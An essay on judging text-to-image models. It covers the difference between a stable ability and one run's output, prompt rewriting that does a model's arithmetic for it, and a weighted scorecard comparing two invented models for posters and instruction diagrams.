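The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of her language, from performance, what she actually says when she may be tired or interrupted. Someone who loses her way in a long sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar. We can apply the distinction to image models without assuming that they know anything, if competence means a stable ability and performance means what a particular run produces.

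An error is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model gets the same thing right with a different random start or a clearer prompt. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus discusses a system that had trouble drawing a horse riding an astronaut but could do it after people reworded the request. He concludes that the problem lay in connecting the language to the picture. Similarly, Yue and Vance's planted grids showed that a model could draw large crowds even though it couldn't draw them when asked, which is mostly what users need it to do.

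Help from a language model can also hide an ability the image model lacks. A language model could work out that 23 dice add up to 131 if sixteen show a six and seven show a five, and put that in the prompt. The image model then only has to draw them. Rewriting the prompt helped most on tasks like this, where the answer has to be worked out. GPT-Image-2.5's strict score on them rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The whole image system can then do the task, but the language model does the arithmetic.

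Rewriting prompts didn't help on every task. On tasks about space and perspective, the strict score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Another rewriting program, PromptEnhancer, barely changed the overall score. When a model keeps making errors despite several random starts, clear wording and real help, the best explanation is that it lacks the ability, at least until somebody finds a kind of help that works.

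A correct image can also mislead. A model that always draws five tigers will get "five tigers in the snow" right every time, even though it can't count. A tester can find this out by changing the number in the prompt and seeing whether the number of tigers in the picture changes to match. Marcus similarly says that many different mechanisms can lead to the same output, so one picture reveals little about how the system works.

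In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander compares the models with people. He describes giving a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had used to show that a language model lacked common sense. He argues that people's picture of the world is also a messy approximation, so silly mistakes don't prove that a model has no picture at all. That seems right about single mistakes, but less convincing about a mistake that a model makes whenever a prompt has a certain form. A model with fixed weights won't learn to stop making that mistake, as a child eventually would.

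### A poster and an instruction diagram

How much an error matters depends on what the picture is for. Take two invented models. Model A makes beautiful pictures and is careless with details, while Model B is plainer and more exact. The marks are out of 100:

| Quality | Model A | Model B | Weight for a poster | Weight for a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | 92 | 60 | 60% | 10% |
| Right objects | 98 | 95 | 30% | 30% |
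| Right numbers | 70 | 92 | 10% | 20% |
| Right labels | 90 | 99 | 0% | 40% |
| **Total for a poster** | 91.6 | 73.7 | | |
| **Total for a diagram** | 88.6 | 92.5 | | |

A designer making a poster for a winter festival should choose Model A. If it draws five tigers in the snow where she asked for six, the poster still works, and she can make ten versions and pick the best. (A zoo advertising the arrival of its six tigers would need a higher weight for numbers.)

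For a diagram of how to fit a bicycle brake, the two models' totals are close, but the models can differ greatly in how often they get every label right. Suppose the diagram has eight labels, and the mark for labels is the chance that each one is right. If the errors are independent, all eight are right in 0.9⁸ = 43% of Model A's diagrams and 0.99⁸ = 92% of Model B's. Good looks can't make up for labelling the gear as a brake, so the marks shouldn't be averaged. It would be better to reject any diagram with a wrong label and compare only the rest on looks.

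Someone who knows bicycles could still use Model A by checking each diagram and trying again if it's wrong, which would take between two and three attempts on average. The person following the instructions can't do that, because she needs the diagram to show her which part is the brake.

### Fault and understanding

Filling in that scorecard doesn't require finding an intention in either model. A model can fail without intentions, just as brakes can fail without attempting anything. Some people might still argue that such a model can't be at fault, since it never tried to draw the right thing. Its lack of intentions does mean there is nobody inside it to blame, but the label on the gear is still wrong.

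The argument does contain a useful warning about standards. Researchers can always find a prompt that a model gets wrong. A low score on the hardest 801 prompts they could devise isn't by itself a defect in a product for making birthday cards, but it becomes one if the company advertises accurate diagrams or people reasonably depend on them.

Neither a good FID nor high marks from a single judge supports the argument that a model with high enough scores must understand the prompt, or intend to carry it out. A model could get every number of tigers wrong and still have a good FID, and a single judge might reward good lettering more than the correct number of turtles. Consistent success on new prompts, with people checking the pictures, is much better evidence, and on Alexander's view it could eventually amount to understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding a bicycle includes knowing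 what its brakes are for would also want correct labels, and perhaps correct answers about what happens when a cable snaps.

Even then, the scores wouldn't establish an intention. A three-line program that pastes the same drawing of a tiger six times would always get the number right. GPT-6 Astra's code, an image model with a good prompt and a painter could all produce six tigers, and a judge who saw only the pictures would have to give them the same mark for counting. Low scores don't rule out an intention either. A four-year-old who draws a hand with seven fingers still meant to draw a hand, though she would score very badly on GenOlympiad.
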